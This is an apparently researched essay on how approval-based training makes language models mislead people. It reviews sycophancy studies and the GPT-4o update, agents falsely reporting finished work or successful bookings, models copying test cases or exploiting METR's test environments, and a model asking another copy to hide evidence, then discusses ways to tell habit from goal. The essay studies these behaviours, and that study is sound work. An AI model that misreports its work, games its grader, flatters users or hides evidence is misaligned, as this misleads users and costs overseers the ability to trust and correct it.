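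As a control, the team repeated the training with the oracle reward, which a model earned only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. People judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell, and false approvals increased much less than with the other rewards. Nothing in this reward encouraged good explanations, so the freelancers often found the arguments unconvincing and marked themselves as unsure.

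Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the network's internal activity. A similar detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. Theirs did little better than chance on the model trained to pass two simple tests. Perhaps nothing inside that model marked its programs as wrong, or perhaps the detector measured the wrong signal.

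### Faults in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that these results reveal little about ordinary RLHF. They reran the code for the question-answering experiment that used the general reward model. As in the original, the reward rose and accuracy did not. But their trained models each gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The published starting model already chose B in 88.5% of cases before this training.

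They looked for the cause in the code and found that it cut the model's input to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of a typical passage. When they asked GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, it judged that they lacked enough information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. Some shortening was unavoidable because Llama 2 can read only 4,096 tokens, but the code cut much more than that limit required.

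The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument to be scored. Without the passage, they could not check quotations and could score only how convincing the argument sounded. In most cases, the policy could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not have recognised it, so training could raise the reward only by making arguments more persuasive.

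The programming task had a milder version of the problem. A limit of 384 tokens cut off the problem description in about 30% of cases (35% in Chandna and colleagues' summary). The limit also applied to the programs and may have favoured the dense code that the students found hard to read.

For their corrected run, the critics switched to Llama 3.1, which can read far longer texts, gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward, compared with a slight fall from about 52% to 50% in the original. (Their appendix gives the improvement as 36% to 70%.)

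The rerun covers only one of the three setups. The critics did not retrain a model with the task-specific reward or on the programs, and no people judged the outputs, so nobody knows how the corrections would change the rate of false approvals. Each run took eight large processors about three days, and the critics had a small academic computing budget.

One of their own results also complicates their explanation. They kept the new model and the written reasoning but went back to the shortened passages and again withheld the passage from the reward model. Accuracy barely rose above chance, yet they no longer saw reward hacking, which they define as a rising reward with falling accuracy. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not improve, but it cannot be the whole reason accuracy fell in the original. They nevertheless write that the reward hacking was "entirely due to" the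 two faults. Their definition is also too narrow for this purpose, because it excludes a model that earns more reward while its accuracy stays flat. Wen and colleagues' main finding was that approval rose while accuracy stayed flat.

The original team stood by the result, replying that popular training software commonly shortens long texts and that many companies, unlike the leading laboratories, may be unable to afford training on full ones. They said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. An appendix to their paper lists the reward model's inputs, which do not include the passage, but the paper does not discuss the choice. They also described the setup as a model organism, meaning a system that researchers build to study a fault. That description is hard to reconcile with the paper, which contrasts its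 own "standard, innocuous practices" with experiments that deliberately induce misleading behaviour.

The comparison with hurried people is only partly convincing. Nobody could have read the 5,000-token passage in three minutes, since that takes about a quarter of an hour, but a freelancer could look up a suspicious quotation. The reward model was a weaker evaluator than the people it stood in for.

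Nobody has repeated the human part of the study. The critique concerns why training produced such persuasive errors, and gives no reason to doubt what the evaluators did. The control run with the oracle reward is evidence that the choice of reward mattered. That run also raised accuracy on the questions, so if it used the same shortened passages, the policy must have been able to learn something from them. The faults affect the programming result less than the question-answering result, since most problem descriptions were intact and the reward resembled the way people judged programs. The critics would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of the programming result. But that result rests on ten students, and the rise in their individual error rates was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

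The evidence supports a narrower claim, that when a reward cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, training on it can make wrong answers more persuasive, even to people whose verdicts played no part in the training. We don't know how often ordinary RLHF uses such a reward, and the question-answering figures are probably too high for a developer whose reward model can read the source text.

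### Optimising for users' approval

Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they consider the evidence stronger when the approval comes from users than when it comes from paid annotators. Carroll had helped lead an earlier study of optimising for user approval, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its output, so it can benefit only from tricks that work on annotators in general. A conversation with a user, however, contains many clues about what that person will reward.

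Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in four settings on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by another language model. In one setting, the user asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often told users that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rated the assistant well if it encouraged them. The starting model had been through safety training and behaved well in most of the settings, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion weights learned similar behaviour.

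Most people who confide in a chatbot about drugs would presumably not reward encouragement. The team therefore repeated this part with only a small share of "gameable" users, whose background information described them as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model encouraged those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The same thing happened when the background text set these users apart by something other than gullibility.

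An example with invented scores shows why the rarity of gameable users offers so little protection. Suppose the 2% of users who are gameable rate encouragement +1 and good advice −1, and everyone else does the opposite. Giving everyone good advice scores an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and giving everyone encouragement scores −0.96. A policy that gives each group what it rewards scores 1.00. Ratings from the other 98% don't penalise this policy, because it gives those users good advice. A developer would see satisfaction rise by only 0.04, and a random sample of 100 conversations would contain about two bad ones.

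Standard tests also failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on public benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy (putting agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy). Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the training total, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false booking confirmations, but the assistant instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

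When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's message. Training had never rewarded the reasoning itself. The researchers call this motivated reasoning but draw no firm conclusions about the model's intent, because written reasoning may not reflect how a network arrives at an answer.

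All the users in these experiments were simulated. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble and wrote the instructions that made some users easy to exploit. The study shows that a model trained this way can learn to find and target such users if they exist, but it cannot show how many there are.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Six months later, a related problem appeared in a public product, ChatGPT. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

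OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together caused GPT-4o's sycophancy by weakening the main reward, which had been holding it in check. One of these changes was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

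The checks before release also favoured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, whose ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. Results on its standard behaviour tests generally looked good too, but none of the tests that governed a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users seemed to like it, a decision it later called wrong. Users' approval had already been part of the training reward, so OpenAI was reusing it as evidence that the training had worked.

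This is the clearest known case in a widely used product, but it isn't an experiment. OpenAI published no figures, and it changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the shift came from the ratings.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher than that of other answers, both when they read answers to hypothetical situations and when they talked with a model live. They also had more confidence in the sycophantic model's competence and integrity. Personal advice has no answer key, so the higher ratings do not prove that the advice was wrong, but a reward built from such ratings would favour agreement.

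*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews evidence that AI systems endorse users' actions more often than people do, even when the actions are unsafe or unethical. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study of medical and mathematical questions with known answers, which found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases. In 14.7% of cases, a model replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one after the user disagreed. The 14.7% figure is the better measure of harm, because the 58.2% also includes cases where the model gave way to a user who was right.

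The effects can outlast the conversation. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes earlier findings that sycophantic answers made people more confident in their own position and less willing to repair a relationship, and that sycophantic help on a technical task could stop them from correcting their misconceptions. Someone who still holds a misconception would not know to rate the answer badly.

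None of this shows that reinforcement learning is the main cause. Williams and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was unclear how much sycophancy came from reinforcement learning and how much from the pretraining text.

### Long tasks that are hard to check

An answer is hard to check in three minutes. It is also hard to check the amount of work a model produces when it spends hours on a project and its user reads a one-page summary. Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 report for Redwood Research mostly concerns two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which he used for long programming and research projects.

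In one project, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they ran code that had not changed. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that preserved backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had really converted the program, it said no.

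In a similar case, a model ran a script to set up new computers and reported that the task was done, even though the script had printed errors. In another project, several copies of a model worked on the same problem in parallel, and Greenblatt had one more copy combine their approaches. One approach's good results came from blatant cheating. The combining model did not point this out until he asked, so he spent time refining a combination that included the cheating.

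The models usually admitted the problem when asked directly, so "outright deception" poorly describes most of these cases. Greenblatt writes that he has not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. The closest case involved a program he had set up to let a model stop only after it wrote a sentence saying it had completed a checklist. The model sometimes wrote the sentence without completing the checklist.

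A second copy of the model, acting as reviewer, caught many of these faults. But the first copy's write-up could persuade the reviewer that the work had succeeded, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Runs that cheated tended to accomplish less but look better, so a reviewer's rating could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress. He also thinks he sees more cheating when he generates several attempts and keeps the best, as one would expect from best-of-n selection if the evaluator overrates some bad outputs. Instructions and reviews tailored to the problem fixed about 80% of one aspect of it and about 50% of a related one.

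These are still one user's impressions of unusually difficult work. Greenblatt often gives the models kinds of tasks they were probably not trained for, and he lets them run for a long time without supervision. He expects much less trouble in ordinary programming where a person follows each step. In many of his examples, it is unclear whether the model was covering up a failure or was not capable enough to notice it. He found that Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete less often than Opus 4.5 but cheated more. He had changed the kind of work he was doing at about the same time, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

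Trehan and Chopra (2026) saw something similar when they had six language-model agents try to produce machine-learning papers from start to finish. Three of the four attempts failed, and one recurring fault was "overexcitement that declares success despite obvious failures". Four attempts are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the observations at least come from a different team and system.

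Anthropic's own tests gave a more favourable picture of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Opus 4.6. Its system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model, describes it as "the best-aligned model that we have released to date". Greenblatt had not used the model, but he guessed from the published documents that it was somewhat better behaved, though not hugely so. One of his reasons was that, on tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, it still cheated about 20% of the time despite clear instructions not to, much like earlier models. He also objects to comparing models on a fixed set of tasks, because the trouble appears mostly on work near the limit of what a model can do, and that limit moves with each new model.

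He estimated a 70% chance, roughly, that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone. Both estimates are for tasks as hard for the models of April 2027 as his tasks were for the models he used. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on work where even experts disagree and checking the work is barely easier than doing it.

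### Copied test cases

The same behaviour can occur in much smaller tasks. A developer asked an AI coding assistant to improve a text classifier by adding new examples to its prompt. The assistant copied the failing test cases into the prompt, so those cases passed, but the classifier was no better at handling messages it had not seen.

The developer turned this into a test by giving four models a spam filter's prompt and its 20 test messages, then asking for about ten varied new examples. Each model had 20 attempts. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never copied a test message. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 11 attempts and disclosed it in 2 of them, while Qwen3-coder did so in 15 and disclosed none. The developer then sent a second message saying that some examples looked identical to the test cases and asking for new ones. Qwen3-coder still supplied copies in 4 of its 15 cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in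 1 of its 11.

The differences between the models are large enough to be real for this task, but the test covered only one task with one wording. Even the perfect results don't rule out occasional copying, since a model that copied in 10% of attempts would still have about a 12% chance of getting through 20 without doing so. The two models that passed also showed a weakness, as neither ever disputed the false accusation of copying in the second message.

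### When the grader is a test suite

METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, found that cheating could change a measurement more than twentyfold. It estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR uses more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

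METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in this way and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted intermediate answers containing hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends on how one treats these attempts.

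| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

A grader that only checked whether the tests passed would have produced the last figure, nearly seven working weeks. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the middle interval extends to more than five working years. The usual method makes the estimate too high when METR fails to notice a cheating attempt and counts it as a success. It makes the estimate too low when a model cheats on a task it could have solved honestly, because the attempt counts as a failure. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust, and warns that the wording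 of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's written reasoning and told METR about incidents during internal use. In some of these incidents, the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

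METR was somewhat reassured by how visible this behaviour was, because a developer that detects and reports it would probably also detect something worse. A later model with far fewer lapses would reassure METR less, since the model might have learned either to behave better or only to avoid being caught. METR does not think ordinary testing before release can tell which, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

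## How can one tell whether the system has a goal of its own?

To tell whether a model aims at approval or merely repeats what earned approval in training, one needs a criterion for having a goal. Researchers have proposed several, which usually give the same result for people but often give different results for trained networks.

### A goal as a way to predict behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He called this the intentional stance. For example, someone playing against a chess program can predict many of its moves by assuming it wants to win, without seeing its code.

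The behaviour of almost anything fits some goal. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a brick arguably has one, if the goal is to do exactly what that brick does. Attributing this goal to the brick doesn't improve our predictions of what it will do, so a useful version of Dennett's criterion has to measure how much attributing a goal improves prediction.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose such a measure. Suppose that a system faces a situation s and chooses one of k options. If it pursues a goal that gives each option d a value U(s, d), they predict that it will choose d with probability

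π_β(d | s) = exp(β · U(s, d)) / Σ exp(β · U(s, d′))

where the sum runs over all k options. Here β describes how reliably the system picks the better ones. At zero it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always chooses the best. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares this prediction with random guessing:

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(d | s)] − log(1/k)

In their example, a mouse can smell whether cheese is on its left or right, and it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting β predicts this rate exactly. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, and the difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese has the maximum MEG, 0.69, and so does one that always runs away, because a negative β predicts that behaviour perfectly.

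A high score for maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is evidence that a system didn't succeed by accident, but success at an easy goal is weaker evidence. MacDermott and colleagues tested agents that moved optimally through a small grid towards a target. When they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, the agents' MEG for reaching it fell because more routes led to success.

The result also depends on which variables the researcher chooses. With a flexible enough set of possible goals, any deterministic system is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative. The score can be misleadingly low if the researcher leaves out the variable the system steers towards. MEG also covers only the situations in which someone observes the system, and a habit can produce the same behaviour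 as a goal in all of them.

One of the team's theorems shows why it is hard to tell a system that wants approval from one that uses approval as a means. If a system's choices can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate variable, the system will appear at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the outcome. Suppose that a model wants to survive training with its present aims intact, and can influence whether it does so only through the evaluator's verdict. Its MEG for the verdict will then be at least as high as its MEG for survival, so a high score for approval cannot rule out a further goal.

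*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a more recent behavioural test, the Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari based on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. It grades a system's purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. To grade purpose, evaluators check whether the apparent goal survives ambiguous instructions and attempts at redirection, and whether the system acts consistently from one turn to the next. The lowest grade is for systems with "no goal representation", but a system could pass all of these checks through persistent habit, without representing a goal.

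### A goal as a search inside the network

Hubinger and colleagues' definition avoids this problem by requiring that the system search internally for options that score high on an objective represented within it. They distinguish the objective used in this search from the one an observer would infer from the system's behaviour. The two may match throughout training but differ in a new setting.

To apply the definition, one has to find out whether the network performs a search. Engineers have built some networks to plan through a tree of predicted states, so the design of those networks shows that they search. For an ordinary language model, researchers would have to work out the algorithm from billions of weights. Hubinger and colleagues were also unsure whether search is the right thing to look for. They assumed that it would give a system coherent objectives, but added in a footnote that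 it might be neither necessary nor sufficient for them.

### A goal as sensitivity to consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) proposes a causal definition of an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

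They illustrate the criterion with another mouse, this time on ice. It chooses left or right, and 75% of the time it ends up on the side it chose. Otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right leads to the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left 30% of the time. Left becomes the better choice if an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice now makes the mouse slip 75% of the time. A mouse that has only learned to go right will keep going right in both cases. One that has learned to head for wherever the cheese usually is will adapt to the moved cheese but not to the slippery ice. Only a mouse that takes account of what its choices lead to will adapt to both.

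The mouse has to know about the change, either from many trials under the new conditions or in some other way. A change made without the mouse's knowledge, after its behaviour is fixed, reveals nothing about its goals.

The answer also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If a heater starts to cool the room, an existing thermostat will carry on as before, so it is not an agent. The thermostat and the engineers who design it are together an agent, because the engineers would have designed it differently for a heater that cools. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally is not, since the policy's behaviour would change only with retraining.

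Language models complicate this last point. Their weights are frozen after training, but a prompt can include the information that the consequences of an answer have changed. A frozen model that changes its answers in response could meet the causal criterion without retraining.

### How much of its ability a system uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, start from a known goal and measure how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue it:

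GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

A weak model that does its best gets 1, and a strong model that makes no effort gets close to 0.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement had a random error of about 10%. The researchers first recorded how accurately the model estimated a single block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured that carefully during the full task. Most of the eight models they tested in spring 2025 fell short of the simulated height, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

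Everitt and colleagues interpret the shortfall as unwillingness to use an ability, but it might also reflect difficulty combining abilities that the model can use separately. In either case, the researcher chooses the goal to be measured, so the measure cannot show what else the model might be pursuing.

### Four systems compared

The best-of-n example from earlier had three kinds of answer, which the evaluator scored 0.8 (right), 0.3 (wrong and plain) and 0.9 (wrong and polished). Imagine four systems that produce such answers:

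- a program that returns the same polished wrong answer to everything
- the frozen generator, with a selector that keeps the best of 64 answers
- the policy trained on the evaluator's scores at β = 40, which gives polished wrong answers 82% of the time
- a model that works out what its grader rewards and therefore always gives a polished wrong answer

For both numerical measures, the goal is a high score from the evaluator. A system that chooses at random gives each of the three kinds of answer a third of the time, and one that fully uses its abilities always scores 0.9. The highest possible MEG is log 3, or about 1.10.

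| Criterion | Constant reply | Best-of-64 | Model trained on approval | Model that reasons about its grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | No: "it repeats itself" predicts as well | Generator no, whole system yes | Yes, in familiar cases | Yes |
| Internal search | No | Generator no, whole system yes | Unknown without looking inside | Yes, if the reasoning determines the answer |
| Sensitivity to consequences | No | Generator no, whole system yes | No, except together with its training | Yes, if it adapts to news about the grader |
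| MEG | 1.10 | Generator 0.01, whole system 0.94 | 0.63 | 1.10 |
| Use of abilities (GD) | 1.00 | Generator −0.16, whole system 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The constant reply and the model that reasons about its grader give identical answers, so they score the same on both numerical measures. On the other criteria, they fall at opposite extremes. MEG compares the goal only with random guessing, so it doesn't account for a simpler explanation that predicts the reply just as well. Kenton and colleagues raise much the same objection to an earlier measure, which judged a system by how briefly its behaviour could be described in terms of an objective and would count the rock in the pipe as an agent.

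Most of the disagreement about best-of-64 disappears once one specifies which system is meant. The model trained on approval is harder to judge. Assuming that it wants approval helps to predict its answers. The causal criterion implies that it has no such goal, unless we count the training process as part of the system. The internal criterion cannot be applied until someone finds out how the network works.

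The numerical measures are still useful for describing what training did. On the evaluator's scores, training raised GD from −0.16 to 0.92. If we replace those scores with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, GD is 0.40 for the generator and −0.23 for the trained policy, which is worse than random choice. Training made the outputs much better suited to scoring well and worse suited to being right, whether or not the network aims at either.

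In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any such measure can be objective. Saying that a mouse wants cheese leaves open whether it wants this piece or any piece, and whether it would still go for the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow. Each answer describes a slightly different goal, and the same behaviour may fit many of them. In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the researcher models its choices. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes only how well a formal model fits a system.

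A model that seeks approval might be pursuing a high score from this grader, a high score from any grader, or the appearance of a finished task. A researcher can make progress without a complete description of the goal. If two descriptions predict different behaviour in an experiment, the result can favour one over the other. If no possible experiment separates them, it's hard to see what a developer would lose by ignoring the difference.

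### Changing what the grader rewards

The causal criterion suggests telling a model that its grader has changed, without retraining it, and checking whether its answers change. Suppose that training has rewarded the model for long answers, and that the new grader prefers short ones. A habit of writing at length should persist, while a model that aims at a high score should switch to short answers at once. If nobody tells the model about the new grader, it will keep writing long answers whether it has a habit or a goal, because it has no reason to change. If the developer retrains it with the new grader, it will switch to short answers in either case.

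A model that only follows instructions may also switch, because it could treat "the grader prefers short answers" as a request for a short answer. To separate the two explanations, the experimenter can have the user ask for a long answer and mention elsewhere that an automatic grader gives high marks to short ones. A model that aims to satisfy the user will write a long answer, while one that aims for a high score will write a short one. It also helps to choose a feature that no grader has rewarded before, such as mentioning a river in every answer, so that the model cannot rely on habit.

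Another version tells the model that its score is already fixed. This removes any reason to hide errors for a better score, but a habit of hiding them should continue. The model might not believe the message, though, so continuing to hide errors is weaker evidence than stopping.

The experiments by Williams and colleagues, in which a model encouraged harmful behaviour only among users likely to reward it, nearly meet the requirements of such a test. But training had rewarded the model for each pairing of user and reply, so it could have learned the pairings as separate habits. A stricter test would introduce an unfamiliar kind of user and tell the model what that user rewards.

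Changing the setting, like moving the coin in the video game, can also show which feature a system's behaviour follows, but not whether the system searches for that feature or reacts to it by habit.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined such tests in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B move through small mazes, presented as text, towards a goal square. They rotated and reflected the mazes and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance, so it was not just repeating moves that suited one layout.

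They then added a key and a locked door that blocked the route. The model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves that took the model off the best route, 75% went towards the key. In another maze, two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key. The model picked up the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal 71% of the time, compared with 76% in the same maze without a key.

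The behaviour suggests a mix of habit and goal pursuit. The model usually did what the goal required, including the extra step when it was necessary, but an object that usually matters in such puzzles distracted it. To test for approval-seeking in a similar way, one could tell the model that its current grader never sees a feature that past graders rewarded, such as a checklist of completed steps. If the model still writes checklists, it may be acting partly from habit, even if it adapts to the grader in other ways.

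Arghal and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, with approximate positions for the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. After the model wrote out its reasoning, its activity contained less of the wider map and the longer plans, and more about the next move.

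This allows a researcher to judge the model's choices against its own representation of the maze. A wrong turn may be the best move if that representation is inaccurate. The equivalent test for approval would be to find a representation of the expected verdict and check whether the model's choices follow it even when it is wrong. Finding this information with a probe doesn't prove that the network uses it, so the researcher would also have to alter the representation and see whether the output changes. Choices are easier to judge in a maze, where the best move from every position is known, than in a month of research work, where nobody has such a reference.

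### Two explanations of overstated work

In Redwood Research's report, Ryan Greenblatt attributes the coding agents' false claims to have finished their work to a jumble of heuristics, together with motivated reasoning. He compares these to subconscious drives, and doubts that the models are actively optimising for apparent success. Alternatively, a model may have learned to aim for what training rewarded. If graders rewarded work that looked complete, a model with the single goal of making its work look complete would also produce confident summaries, excuses and missing steps.

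Several of Greenblatt's observations are relevant, though none is decisive. The models tended to skip the harder parts of a task, especially when the omission was not obvious. When an AI reviewer pointed out a gap, they often called it future work or a documented limitation, or cited time limits that did not exist. They were much more responsive when a human user hinted that something needed doing. This looks like sensitivity to whose opinion counts, but training may simply have taught them to treat a user's hints as instructions.

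The timing of the stops is similarly ambiguous. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of context, the amount of text it can take in at once. A model might do that to avoid failing the task by exceeding the limit. Opus 4.6 has a limit five times as large, a million tokens, but tended to stop at roughly 500,000 to 700,000. Trying to avoid the limit would not explain stopping that early. A habit of stopping after a lot of work would explain it, but so would an expectation that graders prefer shorter runs.

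In the most suggestive case, the models set up reviewers themselves, and the instructions they wrote sometimes led to much less critical reviews. Greenblatt tentatively attributes this to a general tendency to play down problems, which carried over to the instructions, though a model trying to secure a good verdict would also have a reason to write them that way.

Researchers could separate these explanations by telling the model that it will score higher if its reviewer finds more genuine faults. A model that aims at the score should then ask for a harsh review, while one with a habit of playing down problems should still ask for a mild one. Researchers could also make the usual signs of success useless, for example by having the grader read only the program's log instead of the summary. If the model starts to tidy up the log while the faults remain, it is more likely to be aiming to look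 successful, whereas if it keeps polishing the summary, habit is the better explanation.

The models admitted their failures when Greenblatt asked, which is evidence that they weren't determined to conceal them. But they could still have been aiming at approval, since a model with that goal might expect to be rewarded for answering a direct question honestly. A better test would be to ask when the model has good reason to think that admitting a failure will lower its score and that a lie will go unnoticed.

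There may be no sharp boundary between a set of habits and a goal. Habits that cover enough situations can produce much the same behaviour as a goal, and a goal may work only in situations that resemble training. In practice, it matters how far the behaviour extends, because a developer can remove a single habit by changing the situations that trigger it, while a model with a general goal may respond to each fix by finding another way to look successful.

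### The performer and the character

Asking the model what it wants is not a reliable test, because the model may be playing a character. This objection appears in Davis's dialogue about the optimist and the pessimist. An actress can play an honest doctor without being honest or a doctor. Similarly, a language model can write the lines of a helpful assistant without having the assistant's values, so the assistant's denial that it seeks approval reveals little about the system that wrote the denial.

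The objection is right about what a model's statements can show, but it makes a further claim if it assumes that someone with private motives is behind the performance. An actress plays a doctor for reasons that come from her life outside the theatre, such as her career and her rent. A network's writing as an assistant can be explained without any such motives, because training adjusted its weights until it wrote that way. The network can produce many characters, and it may have no character of its own beyond that ability.

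Janus's 2022 essay *Simulators*, which Astral Codex Ten discusses, supports this answer. Janus argued that language models such as GPT continue a text in whatever voice suits it, and that they were none of the kinds of AI earlier safety researchers had debated. But the essay appeared just before ChatGPT, and its argument fits purely pretrained models better than later models that developers also trained for approval. That further training could give all the characters a model voices a shared tendency, or give the network itself an aim that none of them mentions.

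Greenblatt raises a version of this possibility when he writes that the whole model might be more misaligned than its persona. A researcher could investigate it by giving a model the same difficult task in several very different roles, such as an eager assistant, a gloomy inspector and a bored clerk. If only the assistant overstates its work, the tendency probably belongs to that character. If all three overstate their work in the same way, the cause is more likely to be something the roles share. Even that result would not show that the system has a goal of its own, because a network can carry a habit from one role to another.

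### Can an output without a goal be a lie?

When a model falsely reports that it has finished a task, people naturally call the report a lie. Lying usually requires trying to make someone believe something the speaker doesn't believe, so calling the report a lie assumes that the model has a goal. In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) propose the word "bullshit" instead, which they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt.

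In Frankfurt's account, a liar misrepresents the facts or their own beliefs about them, while a bullshitter may say something true and may not want to mislead anyone about the facts. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt as writing that what the bullshitter "does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise". For example, a speaker who strings together impressive phrases to seem well informed is hiding the fact that they weren't trying to be accurate.

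Hicks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bullshit. *Soft bullshit* is speech or text produced without concern for its truth. *Hard bullshit* also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. Humphries writes in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit* that the difference "ultimately comes down to intentions or lack thereof". Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because its designers built it to write text that looks truthful and the program cannot care whether it is. They suggest more tentatively that it may produce hard bullshit, if we count it as having intentions because of how people designed it.

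That suggestion resembles Kenton and colleagues' treatment of the thermostat, which attributes the apparent purpose to the device and its makers together. It has the same drawback, because an intention that comes from the design process gives no reason to expect the finished network to find new ways of misleading people when the old ones stop working.

The soft version fits a null model or a constant reply well, but it may be too simple for a trained language model. A network can contain information about what is true without having any concern for truth. When the coding agents admitted on request that they had left work undone, they used information that was missing from their summaries, though they may have worked it out only when asked. Training can also reward correct answers directly, which makes the network's outputs depend on the truth even if the network doesn't care about it.

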